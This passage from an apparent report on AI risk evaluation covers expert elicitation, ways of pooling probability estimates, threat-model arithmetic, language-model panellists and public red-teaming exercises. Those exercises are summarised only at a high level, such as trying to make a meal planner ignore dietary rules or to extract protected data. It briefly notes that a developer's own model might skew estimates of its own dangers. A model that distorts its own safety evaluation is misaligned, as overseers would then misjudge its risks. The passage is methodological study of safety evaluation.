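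When experts disagree about standards, reporting separate scores for each school is more informative. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their clinical framework before they begin and labelling their ratings with it. In the four-reply example, a decision-maker would then see that the third reply satisfies both schools and the first two satisfy only one each. The method needs several raters per school, and the designer must define the schools in advance, because anyone who looks for clusters in finished scores will find some.

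Publishing the full distribution of scores avoids having to define schools and lets other people try their own groupings later. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* also reports that measures which use the whole distribution reach significance more efficiently. But someone still has to decide how many ratings of "dangerous" are too many, and if the designer waits until the results are in, they can choose a rule that fits them.

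These options work best together. The designer can keep every individual rating, use adjudication for disputes about what a reply contains, and report results separately for each school of thought when the dispute is about what makes a reply good. A majority vote is then adequate for the remaining differences, as long as any rating of serious harm triggers a review.

### Fringe views

Seeking disagreement can distort a panel. If 95 of 100 specialists hold one view and a designer recruits one person from each side, a view held by 5% of the field gets half the seats. Forum AI similarly worries that pursuing a "perfectly balanced nose count" can lead designers to neglect experts' ability to reason independently and understand positions they do not hold, which it considers more important.

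The objection is much weaker for design work than for scoring. If a dissenter says that a laboratory exam leaves out the hardest step, the others can check whether she is right without giving her opinion any special weight. If she is wrong, they lose only a few hours. In scoring, her opinion directly affects the result, so the designer should ask more of her. She should know the relevant part of the threat model from her own work, give an item the same score if she unknowingly scores it twice, and be able to say what evidence would change her mind. Someone who insists that language models cannot help novices, and who would not accept any trial as evidence against that, does not meet the last requirement.

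How many panel seats each school of thought gets is also a separate decision from how much weight its scores get. A panel recruited for its range of views shows which positions exist and what follows from each, but its average doesn't show how common they are. The same is true of Rastogi's groups, which were nearly equal in size by design. If there is a good survey of the field, the designer can use it to weight the scores. Otherwise, it is safer to report each school's scores separately.

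The objection is much weaker on questions of value. Evidence can show that a small minority is wrong about where beginners fail in a laboratory, but a view on whether a chatbot should remind users that it is a machine is not wrong just because few people hold it.

Someone must still decide which views are fringe, and a designer who works for the developer may be tempted to label inconvenient critics that way. If the designer lists the rejected candidates and the reasons for rejecting them before scoring begins, outsiders can check those decisions. The choice of raters matters most when the designer requires a model to pass under every school of thought, because one badly chosen rater can then block a release.

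## Collecting and combining experts' probability estimates

Unlike scores for a chatbot's replies, many of the numbers in a threat model concern things nobody has observed, such as the chance that a criminal group with a more capable model would break into a company's network. Evaluators obtain these numbers through expert elicitation.

The best-known way to collect and combine experts' estimates is the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over repeated rounds. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed it in the 1950s. The organisers have to decide how to phrase the questions, what to tell the experts and how to turn many answers into one estimate.

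### How SaferAI questions its experts

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, uses a variant of the Delphi method named IDEA, for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, explain how it fits into a risk model, which is a threat model with a number attached to every part. For one type of cyberattack, the expected harm per year is

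number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

SaferAI first sets a baseline for each factor, meaning its value when attackers get no useful help from AI. The baseline comes from crime statistics, incident reports and case studies. The experts then estimate how each factor would change if attackers had a capable model.

The organisers specify how capable the model is by naming a task from a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. They might ask how likely a criminal group is to develop a type of malware if the named task is the hardest coding task its model can solve. The expert assumes the model solves that task more than nine times in ten and usually fails at anything harder. Asking about roughly five tasks of increasing difficulty produces a curve relating benchmark score to risk, so SaferAI can read off an estimate for a new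 model without reconvening the panel. This only works if the benchmark is informative about the step being estimated. SaferAI's cyber risk models use two benchmarks of hacking problems and software flaws even for steps such as deceiving an employee, for which the team had no suitable benchmark.

Each expert begins alone, with the full risk model, the benchmark tasks and the background data. For every factor and every capability level, she answers four questions in this order and writes down her reasons:

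1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest?

The format is meant to reduce overconfidence. People who start from a best guess tend to stay too close to it, and their 90% confidence ranges usually miss the answer far more than 10% of the time. Starting with the extremes makes experts consider how the value could turn out low or high before they commit to an estimate. Experts also state their own confidence in the range instead of fitting it to a preset percentage. If two experts both answer 10% to 40%, one with 60% confidence and the other with 95%, the organisers give the first a much wider probability distribution.

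The organisers then look for the factors on which the experts differ most and bring everyone together to discuss them. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, press the experts on their reasoning. In a Delphi panel, anonymity protects against deference to senior colleagues. Open discussion loses some of that protection, but the experts still answer the second round alone. They receive a summary of the discussion and may leave all their estimates unchanged. The organisers do not ask for consensus, so the final aggregation includes any remaining disagreement.

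SaferAI also tested whether an expert reviewer would notice wrong baseline figures. The team secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities in one model, along with the rationales to match, and the reviewer questioned all three. Murray and colleagues conclude that the review process works as planned, at least for cyberattacks. That conclusion is rather generous, because they had only one reviewer and had warned him that some values might be false. His objections were also mild in two of the three cases. When the team raised the probability of one step from 50% to 85%, he called the figures "probably a little high" and suggested 60%.

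### Nine experts on one ransomware attack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They asked a human panel about one of these, a ransomware attack in which criminals steal and encrypt the files of a small or medium-sized company and demand payment. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. With ten factors and five capability levels, each expert would have to give 50 sets of answers in a full round. To reduce this work, the researchers left out factors whose baseline probability was already 85% or more.

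The experts differed far more over quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than over probabilities. Their estimates of quantities also spread further apart as the benchmark tasks got harder. The researchers note that this may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while a guess about how many criminals a better model would attract has no upper limit. The risk model multiplies quantities by probabilities, so the wide spread in the quantities carries over to the total.

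The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's mean, as one might expect if they knew that most of their colleagues disagreed with them. The correlation between range width and distance from the mean, calculated separately for each expert, ran from 0.08 to 0.80 and averaged 0.38, so some experts adjusted their ranges much more than others. These correlations measure consistency with the group and are weak evidence of accuracy, since all nine experts could be wrong.

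One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline, which implies that criminals would do worse with AI than without it. Another gave the same answer at every capability level. Murray and colleagues suggest that experts may not take in all the information they receive.

A badly worded question could also produce an answer below the baseline. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) later put the same ransomware questions to language models simulating experts. The briefing listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. One question asked only for the size of the payment, but most of the simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, which was too low by a factor of 3.3. The human expert may have misread the same line. Organisers could catch such errors by asking experts to confirm any answer below the baseline.

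### Three answers, several averages

Suppose three experts estimate the chance that a new model gives a novice real help in producing a biological agent, and they answer 0.1%, 1% and 20%. The simplest way to combine them is the linear pool, a weighted average of the probabilities:

*P* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

The weights add up to 1. With equal weights, the result is about 7.0%.

Another method averages the odds, *o* = *p* / (1 − *p*), by multiplying them together and taking the *n*th root. The result is then converted back into a probability:

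*O* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

*P* = *O* / (1 + *O*)

Here the odds are about 0.001, 0.0101 and 0.25. Their geometric mean is 0.0136, which gives a probability of about 1.3%. The median, the middle answer, is 1%.

| Experts' estimates | Mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 20% | 7.0% | 1.3% | 1% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 40% | 13.7% | 1.9% | 1% |
| 0.001%, 1%, 20% | 7.0% | 0.3% | 1% |

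The mean depends almost entirely on the highest estimate and hardly changes if the lowest estimate falls to a hundredth of its value. The geometric mean of odds responds to both ends, and a single estimate of zero would make it zero. An extreme estimate has little effect on the median, whether it is a careless error or a well-founded warning. The choice of method can therefore determine whether a release goes ahead. Someone who thinks an unsafe release would be 19 times as bad as needless safeguards should act if the probability of harm is above 5%. Here the mean is above that threshold and the other two are below it.

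The choice of formula should depend on why the experts disagree. If they hold rival theories of where novices fail, and the designer thinks each theory equally likely to be right, the mean is the correct probability for calculating expected losses. If they share a theory but each made a rough estimate from different bits of evidence, the geometric mean of odds is often more sensible, because it keeps one high guess from dominating. As with rules for combining scores, the designer should choose the formula in advance and publish the individual estimates.

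Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, proposed giving more weight to experts who have shown that they judge uncertainty well. In his "classical model", experts first answer seed questions, to which the organisers know the answers or soon will. For each, the expert states the values she thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These three values create four bands, and a well-calibrated expert should find 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers in them. Her weight is then

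*w* ∝ *C* × *K* if *C* ≥ *α*, and otherwise 0.

*C* is the calibration score, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show at least as large a mismatch by chance. *K* measures how informative her answers are, which mostly means how narrow her ranges are. *α* is a minimum calibration score. The organisers rescale the weights to add up to 1 and use them in a linear pool.

Overconfidence sharply lowers an expert's score. On 20 seed questions, the ideal record is 1, 9, 9 and 1. An expert whose record is 2, 8, 8 and 2 has a calibration score of about 0.62. One whose record is 5, 5, 5 and 5, with half the true answers outside her ranges, scores about 0.00014 and has almost no influence. If the three biology experts earned weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on the seed questions, their pooled estimate would be about 2.4%.

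Weighting experts by their performance on seed questions seems fairer than weighting them equally, but the seed questions need to resemble the real one. Nobody has a list of known success rates for novices making biological weapons. The results of forthcoming uplift trials could provide seed questions, and Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions for such trials in cybersecurity. Performance weights also don't always change the combined estimate much. In an earlier study of how melting ice sheets will raise sea level, which Lorenz and Fritz reproduced with language models, the performance-weighted median for 2050 was close to the equal-weight one.

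SaferAI uses an equal-weight linear pool in its final results. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times. During the discussion, the organisers show the median to limit the effect of outliers, so the experts may discuss a much lower figure than the final one. In the ransomware study, a few very high values pulled the human panel's mean total risk above the 75th percentile of its distribution.

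### Multiplying along the threat model

A threat model needs estimates for several steps, and an attacker must usually pass all of them. By the chain rule of probability,

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of forming a workable plan, then a 30% chance of obtaining the materials, a 10% chance of producing the agent and a 40% chance of releasing it effectively. The product is 0.6%. If every estimate were 1.5 times as high, the product would be 3.0%, five times as high.

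Independent errors partly cancel. If each of the four estimates is typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about four. But if one mistake doubles all four estimates, the product will be 16 times too high. A shared mistake can also lower the estimates. Murray and colleagues give the example of testers failing to draw out a model's full ability, which makes every factor that depends on its benchmark score too low. They expect that if the risk models included the probability of this failure, it would outweigh any other parameter.

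Mistakes about dependence between steps can be as large. If half of all attackers are skilled and pass each of three steps 90% of the time, while the other half pass each step 10% of the time, the average success rate is 50% at every step. Multiplying these averages gives 12.5%, but 36.5% of attackers pass all three steps, because those who pass the first are mostly skilled. Attackers who pass the first step have an 82% chance of passing the second, and those who pass both have an 89% chance of passing the third. Experts therefore need to estimate the success rate at each step among attackers who passed the earlier ones.

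The same arithmetic applies to disagreement between experts. If one expert puts each of three steps at 90% and another puts each at 10%, averaging their estimates for each step and then multiplying gives 12.5%. Multiplying each expert's estimates first and then averaging gives 36.5%. SaferAI avoids the lower figure by drawing all the estimates from one expert at a time.

SaferAI still does not model the dependence between an attack's chance of success and the number of attackers, although easier attacks would probably attract more people. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts, observes that most current models assume their parameters are independent and that this assumption is rarely justified. Accounting for every possible correlation is hard, because a model with five parameters has 10 pairs that might be correlated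 and a model with ten has 45.

Current practice can fall far short of a full elicitation. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares companies' thresholds by multiplying conditional probabilities for the stages of a cyberattack. However, it neglects correlations between stages and uses its own illustrative figures where a mature version would use IDEA estimates. It applies the same structure to biological risk and concludes that the evidence is too limited to support a numerical estimate.

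A long chain can also understate an attack's probability by leaving out routes. If an attacker can get in either by deceiving an employee (probability *a*) or by exploiting a software flaw (*b*), and the two are independent, the chance of getting in is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). A model that lists only one route underestimates this chance. Risk analysts can add an allowance for routes nobody has listed, but SaferAI set it to zero for simplicity. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that finer steps are easier to estimate but that an expert judging a broad step may implicitly allow for routes that a detailed model omits.

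### What 272 experts agreed on

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger Delphi study, on AI risks in general. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and questioned them in three rounds between September and November 2025; 214 completed all three. In the second and third rounds, the experts saw anonymous comments and charts of the group's ratings, and could change their answers.

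The study covered 24 kinds of risk. Each expert rated only those she knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. To rate severity, she divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that the risk might cause in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. She did this once for a future with no additional measures against AI risks and once for a future in which governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

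| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures (%) | With pragmatic measures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5 | 12 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0 | 12 |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0 | 11 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6 | 7 |
| False information | 12.8 | 5 to 10 |

Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With them, five still exceeded 10% and none fell below 5%.

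These percentages are averages of the experts' probabilities, like the 7.0% in the three-expert example, so a group of very worried experts can raise them well above what most of the panel believes. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. They add that domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their peers.

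The definition of catastrophe is another problem. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a pilot because some risks already exceeded the lower amount every year. Even $100 billion may be low for cyberattacks. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion for the yearly global cost of cybercrime, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. On the central estimate, AI would need to add only 4% to each year's cost to cause $100 billion in extra losses over five years. Two experts who agree about what will happen could therefore give very different probabilities of catastrophe. One who adds up losses in this way could call it almost certain, while one who pictures a million deaths could call it very unlikely.

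The researchers applied a consensus rule only to two other sets of ratings, which covered how vulnerable various groups are to each risk and how responsible they are for addressing it. Experts gave these ratings on a five-point scale, and consensus required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to match it exactly. For most risks, the experts agreed that developers of general-purpose AI bear high or primary responsibility. They also gave governments, regulators and standards bodies high responsibility, and rated users and the wider public as the most vulnerable.

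The experts agreed much less about the middle of the scale. Of the vulnerability ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81% reached consensus, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The 60% requirement for consensus accounts for some of this gap. When the median is 5 on a five-point scale, at least half the experts must have answered 5, so the requirement is nearly met, but a median of 3 is possible even if few experts chose 3.

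Saeri and colleagues consider the remaining disputes about vulnerability largely empirical and those about responsibility largely normative, such as whether a company that rents out computing power should be held responsible for what its customers build. For severity, they reported distributions and applied no consensus rule. This was sensible because two experts' estimates can have the same average even when one expects moderate harm and the other expects either no harm or a disaster. They suggest adversarial collaboration for disagreements that the Delphi method could not resolve. In this approach, opponents agree in advance on what evidence would count.

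### Representing the range of defensible views

In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute each conducted a large study of earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the eastern United States, and the two studies gave very different results for the same sites. One of the Livermore study's five experts on ground motion raised the average so much that the laboratory published results with and without that expert's input. Regulators and industry then set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which concluded in 1997 that the main pitfalls in such studies were more procedural than technical.

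The committee's procedure, also known as SSHAC, aims to represent the centre, body and range of the views that informed specialists would hold if they had studied all the evidence. It does not seek consensus or simply average the panel's opinions. Later guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refers to "technically defensible interpretations". A theory belongs in the result if it can be defended, even when nobody on the panel prefers it.

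The SSHAC procedure separates roles that an ordinary expert panel mixes together. Proponents argue for a particular theory, and resource experts supply data. Evaluators question both and must judge every theory on its merits, including those they dislike. Peer reviewers follow the work from the start so they can object while the evaluators can still change it. The simplest of the procedure's four levels needs only a small team. The more elaborate levels involve a series of workshops to examine the data, hear proponents challenge one another and test a provisional model.

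The evaluators record their conclusions in a logic tree, in which each branch is a defensible theory with a weight. They calculate the hazard along every path and publish the whole distribution. In the biology case, one branch might represent the theory that novices fail mainly because they lack information, with a weight of 0.3 and a 15% chance that the model gives real help. The other might represent the theory that they fail because they lack hands-on skill, with a weight of 0.7 and a 0.5% chance of real help. The weighted mean is 4.85%, just below a threshold of 5%. A decision-maker who saw only the mean might release the model, but the tree shows that raising the first weight to 0.32 would reverse the decision, so an experiment on where novices fail would be worth running.

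The method would help AI evaluators most with disputes about causes. It also makes the weight given to a view depend less on how many panel members hold it. But it gives the evaluators a great deal of power, since they decide which views are defensible and choose the weights. Seismologists can check some of these judgments against earthquake records, whereas AI evaluators have few attacks to learn from, and attackers adapt. An elaborate SSHAC study also takes years, and the AI model would be obsolete by the time it finished. A developer could still use the separation of roles and the logic tree in a review lasting a few weeks.

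### Language models as panellists

Simulated experts are language models that answer an elicitation in the role of specialists. The main argument for using them is that they save human experts' time. SaferAI's procedure takes up to a month of part-time work from each expert for a single risk model. For the cyber study, the researchers therefore gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented professional profiles and had it estimate the factors for all nine scenarios. One human expert checked the uplift estimates for implausible values.

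Murray and colleagues could compare the human and simulated panels on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. As a result, the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was much larger, sometimes more than ten times as large. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more closely. They sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable model, which makes little sense when that model can do everything the weaker one can. The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

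Lorenz and Fritz make the best case so far for simulated panels. Fritz also co-wrote the cyber study. In their panels, language models play both the experts and the mediator who summarises each round. Because nobody knows the true values of the quantities in a risk model, Lorenz and Fritz test the panels on related questions with known answers. They hide one AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark, show the panel the other agents' results, and ask it to estimate the hidden rate.

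On three benchmarks, estimates from panels of GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.3 to 20.0 points for guessing the average of the other agents. The panels' estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, most of this accuracy disappeared, which they take as evidence that the panels use relevant information.

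The test is a weak proxy for the real task. Most of the improvement came from revealing the agents' names, and a model trained on text about AI agents can often tell from the names which is stronger. Estimating how many criminals would take up ransomware requires different knowledge. The largest error on one benchmark came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen, and risk models require this kind of extrapolation.

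Simulated panels matched human panels in some comparisons but not in others. In an earlier SaferAI study, two groups of experts had estimated how likely attackers were to develop malware with models of different ability. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first group's by 5.0 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed by 16.6. GPT-5.1 can therefore resemble a human panel, but matching one panel is a weak test when human panels differ this much. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated panels tracked the human medians well for probabilities but diverged from them on the numbers of attackers and attempts. For sea level in 2050 under high warming, both models' medians were about half the human median, and for 2300 the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6.

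The panels also express too little uncertainty. The simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true benchmark score only 39% to 80% of the time. Ranges that are too narrow are especially harmful in a risk model, where the highest plausible values may account for most of the expected harm. Five personas running on one model are closer to one expert than to five. In the ransomware study, estimates from different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task in the first round and 0.5 after mediation, while estimates from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8 and 4.4 points.

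Replacing people with language models doesn't solve the shortage of evidence. Jackson and colleagues consider expert judgment a viable source of data but note that experts struggle to give informed estimates without earlier data to calibrate on. A language model given the same limited briefing has the same problem, and it may have learned its answers from the writings of the people it is supposed to replace. Agreement between a panel of models and a panel of experts could therefore mean only that both share the same assumptions. If a developer uses its own model to estimate that model's dangers, a flaw in the model could distort both the test results and the estimate.

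Simulated panels are more convincing for preparing and updating human ones. Lorenz and Fritz found the ambiguity in the ransom question by reading the simulated experts' reasoning. After they reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. They also reran the sea-level study with observations published after the original panel met, which lowered GPT-5.1's medians by 11% to 28%. An organiser could test a questionnaire on several models in an afternoon, fix the questions they misread, and use the human experts' limited time for the quantities on which the models' estimates differ.

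## Involving affected groups and the wider public

Experts have no special authority over how much risk other people should bear. They also use AI systems differently from most people and may never see the failures that others run into. Evaluators and regulators can ask non-experts to do four things, and each requires different people and preparation.

| Task | Whom to recruit | What they need to know | What they produce | Who should answer |
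|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say which harms matter | Members of affected groups | What the system does and who will use it | A ranked list of harms, with examples | The evaluation designer |
| Find failures by testing | Volunteers, or people with relevant experience | The scenario, the rules and the scoring | Conversations with the failures marked | The developer |
| Judge acceptable risk | A random sample of the population | A balanced briefing and access to experts who disagree | A spread of judgments, with reasons | Whoever sets the threshold |
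| Comment on rules | Anyone the rules would affect | The draft and the reasons for it | Written objections and proposals | The body writing the rules |

Most of the exercises described below had a plan for the first four columns. They seldom obliged anyone to answer.

### Choosing which harms to test

Affected groups have the most influence before the designer finalizes the tests. At the first session of the National Academies workshop, recorded in the chapter *Widening Participation in the Design, Development, and Deployment of AI Tools* (2025), Tawanna Dillahunt of the University of Michigan argued for sharing decisions with communities from the outset, because this makes harms easier to anticipate. Gloria Washington of Howard University observed that communities often join the conversation only after something has hurt them, and then bear the burden in time and money.

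Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) involved people early in its late 2024 tests of language models for cultural bias. It worked with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that runs public tests of AI. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), partner institutes in nine Asia-Pacific countries recruited 54 people, mostly experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. They could draw on their own lives as well as their training, though they were not a sample of the public. In two online workshops, the organisers asked each participant for at least ten examples of bias, using categories adapted from an American benchmark. They then voted on the categories of greatest concern in their countries.

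The vote led the organisers to add a category for biases specific to one country. Indian participants had ranked caste first, although the American benchmark has no such category, and Vietnamese participants had raised prejudice against young people. But disability and sexual orientation did not reach the top three in any country, so neither became a named category, even though Indonesian participants had described strong prejudice against gay people. A vote like this favours harms that many participants recognise, so severe bias against a small group can be outvoted in every country. The designer could reserve some places on the list for harms that affect few people but that those people consider serious.

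The choice of which harms to list matters because testers mostly look for what their instructions mention. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 exercises and methods for red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail). It concludes that the instructions limit which harms an exercise can find, and that organisers should publish those instructions. Its experiments used language models as the testers, so they are only indirect evidence about people.

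### Finding failures by public testing

Public red teaming can involve thousands of people. At the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference, 2,244 people tested models from eight organisations and exchanged more than 165,000 messages with them, or about 74 per person, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. *Reality Check* (2025) gives a good reason for using so many testers. It is hard to anticipate what thousands of people will type, so a model is less likely to have seen the test during training.

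The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) combined public testing with expert scoring in its pilot of ARIA, a programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST worked with Humane Intelligence on the red teaming in autumn 2024. Any adult living in the United States could enrol, and 457 did, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), an account by people who helped run the exercises.

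All three scenarios used harmless proxy tasks. Red teamers tried to make an application reveal the plot of a television series, which stood in for leaking private or dangerous information. They also tried to get a meal planner to ignore dietary restrictions and a travel adviser to invent facts. Other volunteers, called field testers, used the applications as ordinary customers would. Both groups then filled in questionnaires, which included a question for red teamers about any harmful results they had seen outside the scenario. This let them report harms the designer had not listed.

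Seven annotators assessed 508 of the resulting dialogues, and NIST combined their labels with the testers' own answers in a risk score from 0 to 10. The published results (NIST, 2025) fit a rule of averaging the annotators' and testers' scores for each kind of human testing, then taking the highest result, including the one from a fixed list of prompts that involved no public testers. The last row of this table shows the result of the same rule without the testers' answers.

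| Source of score | Travel adviser | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts, annotators | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming, annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Red teaming, testers | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| Field testing, annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing, testers | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| Overall score | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |
| Overall score without testers' answers | 3.52 | 3.75 | 6.30 |

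The testers' answers made the travel adviser look safer and the television guide look riskier. The answers had no effect on the meal planner's score, which came entirely from the fixed prompts. So even when an evaluation collects the public's views, the formula may give them no influence on the result. Readers cannot use the three columns to rank the applications, because each had a different task. *Branching Out* (2025) adds that the pilot scores do not yet account for measurement uncertainty.

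The annotators' labels were uncertain too. In the uncalibrated set of 964 judgments, annotators found a violation of the application's rules in 185 cases and none in 445, and gave no yes-or-no answer in the other 334. Violations made up 29% of the definite answers, compared with 18% in a smaller calibrated set, though the two sets may not cover the same dialogues.

The documented changes after the pilot were to NIST's method. NIST plans to decide what each question measures before testing starts, and in September 2026 it published a planning manual for evaluations of this kind.

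At a second event, held at a security conference, Humane Intelligence and a US government partner invited the 30 highest scorers from the online exercise to test products from four owners. Kennedy and colleagues explain that the red teamers also had to judge whether the list of risks they were working from was useful, so they were reviewing the evaluation as well as the products. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, participants found 139 new ways to break the systems, but the results never became public. Organisers can reduce the risk of results going unpublished by committing to a publication date before testing begins.

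### What the Singapore results measure

In Singapore, participants tested four models while behaving like ordinary users. They flagged replies they thought were biased and gave a reason for each flag. An annotator then accepted or rejected it. At the in-person event, annotators accepted 408 of 829 flags in English (49%) and 927 of 1,380 in regional languages (67%). An online round with 308 participants produced another 1,887 accepted flags.

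IMDA takes the gap between languages as an indication that safeguards are weaker outside English, though it warns of confounding factors. The percentages are poor evidence for this. They show how often annotators agreed with participants, but they don't show how often the models failed, because the number of unflagged replies is missing. People affiliated with IMDA judged the English flags, while annotators from each country judged the others, so the gap could come from differences between the judges. Participants flagged more replies in regional languages, which is somewhat better evidence, but they may have been more fluent in those languages.

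The scoring also affected what participants found. IMDA reports that 86% of the accepted flags needed only one prompt. But participants earned three points for succeeding with one prompt and one point for succeeding with three, because the organisers wanted short examples for a benchmark. Some prompts forced a biased answer by making the model choose which of two groups was more criminal. Annotators disliked having to label everything as either harmful or not harmful, and some suggested a sliding scale.

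The next edition, described in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), avoided such disputes because success meant obtaining a specific hidden item. More than 80 participants from 14 countries tried to extract protected data from simulated applications. In one example, a participant needed 58 techniques and more than an hour in English but only one question in Khmer. This is a single case, however, and someone who had already solved the task in English would have found it easier in Khmer.

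IMDA planned to turn the 2024 data into benchmarks, so participants' examples could shape later tests. It also made recommendations to model developers, who are not required to respond.

### When testers belong to the group at risk

People who have experienced a prejudice may recognise it in a model's polite, plausible reply that others would accept. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 people in South Korea who had faced prejudice for attending universities outside Seoul. Each tested a language model for 120 to 150 minutes and received $38. The researchers measured participants' mood, self-esteem and awareness of stigma before and after the session.

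The 20 participants in Kim and colleagues' study used their experience of discrimination to devise strategies for exposing bias. They reported a greater sense of agency, but also stress and negative thoughts about their own group. Since all of them belonged to the targeted group, the study can't show whether outsiders would have found fewer failures. Kim and colleagues do cite earlier work in which members of a targeted group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did.

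Of the 117 people who expressed interest in taking part, the researchers excluded seven who showed signs of trauma and gave them information about counselling. This was the right decision, but such screening can leave out some of the people prejudice has hurt most. Organisers could still ask the people they exclude which harms to test, since this doesn't require them to provoke insults from an AI system.

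### Asking citizens how much risk is acceptable

Ordinary surveys can reach a representative sample cheaply, but respondents have little time to consider trade-offs. In *How Do People Feel About AI?* (2025), a survey of 3,513 UK residents by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 88% thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm. This is clear support for a power to intervene, but regulators can't learn from it when to use that power, because the question didn't define "serious harm" or mention any drawback of stopping the product.

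In deliberative polling, organisers survey a random sample of people, send them balanced briefing material, and bring them together in small groups to discuss it and question experts with different views. They then repeat the survey. In 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab did this with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The participants considered how chatbots should behave, such as whether they should seem human, but did not choose a threshold for catastrophic risk.

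A citizens' panel could help set such a threshold without estimating any probabilities. Each member would only have to say how many times as bad an unsafe release would be as needless safeguards. By the formula for inductive risk given earlier, an answer of 19 implies a threshold of 5%, and 99 implies 1%. Suppose 60 members of a panel of 100 answer 19 and the other 40 answer 99. The median answer gives a threshold of 5%, while the mean answer, 51, gives about 1.9%. If experts put the probability of real help at 3%, the model would need safeguards under the mean but not under the median, so the organisers should choose which average to use beforehand, as with expert estimates.

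Public input has occasionally changed a model. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans which rules an AI system should follow. They used Polis, an online tool where people propose short statements and vote on one another's. It groups people by how they vote and identifies statements that appeal across groups. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers trained a model on the resulting rules and found it less biased than one trained on Anthropic's own rules. Deep Ganguli of Anthropic told the National Academies workshop that outside validation of this result would be valuable. In 2024, Anthropic adopted one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, for its Claude 3 models.

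That was a change in training, and Anthropic chose which principle to adopt. The Collective Intelligence Project has since built Weval, a platform where communities write their own tests. A group supplies questions and describes what a good answer should contain, and language models grade the replies of many systems. This lets people outside AI companies decide what a test measures, but developers still decide what to do with the scores.

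### Drafting the EU Code of Practice

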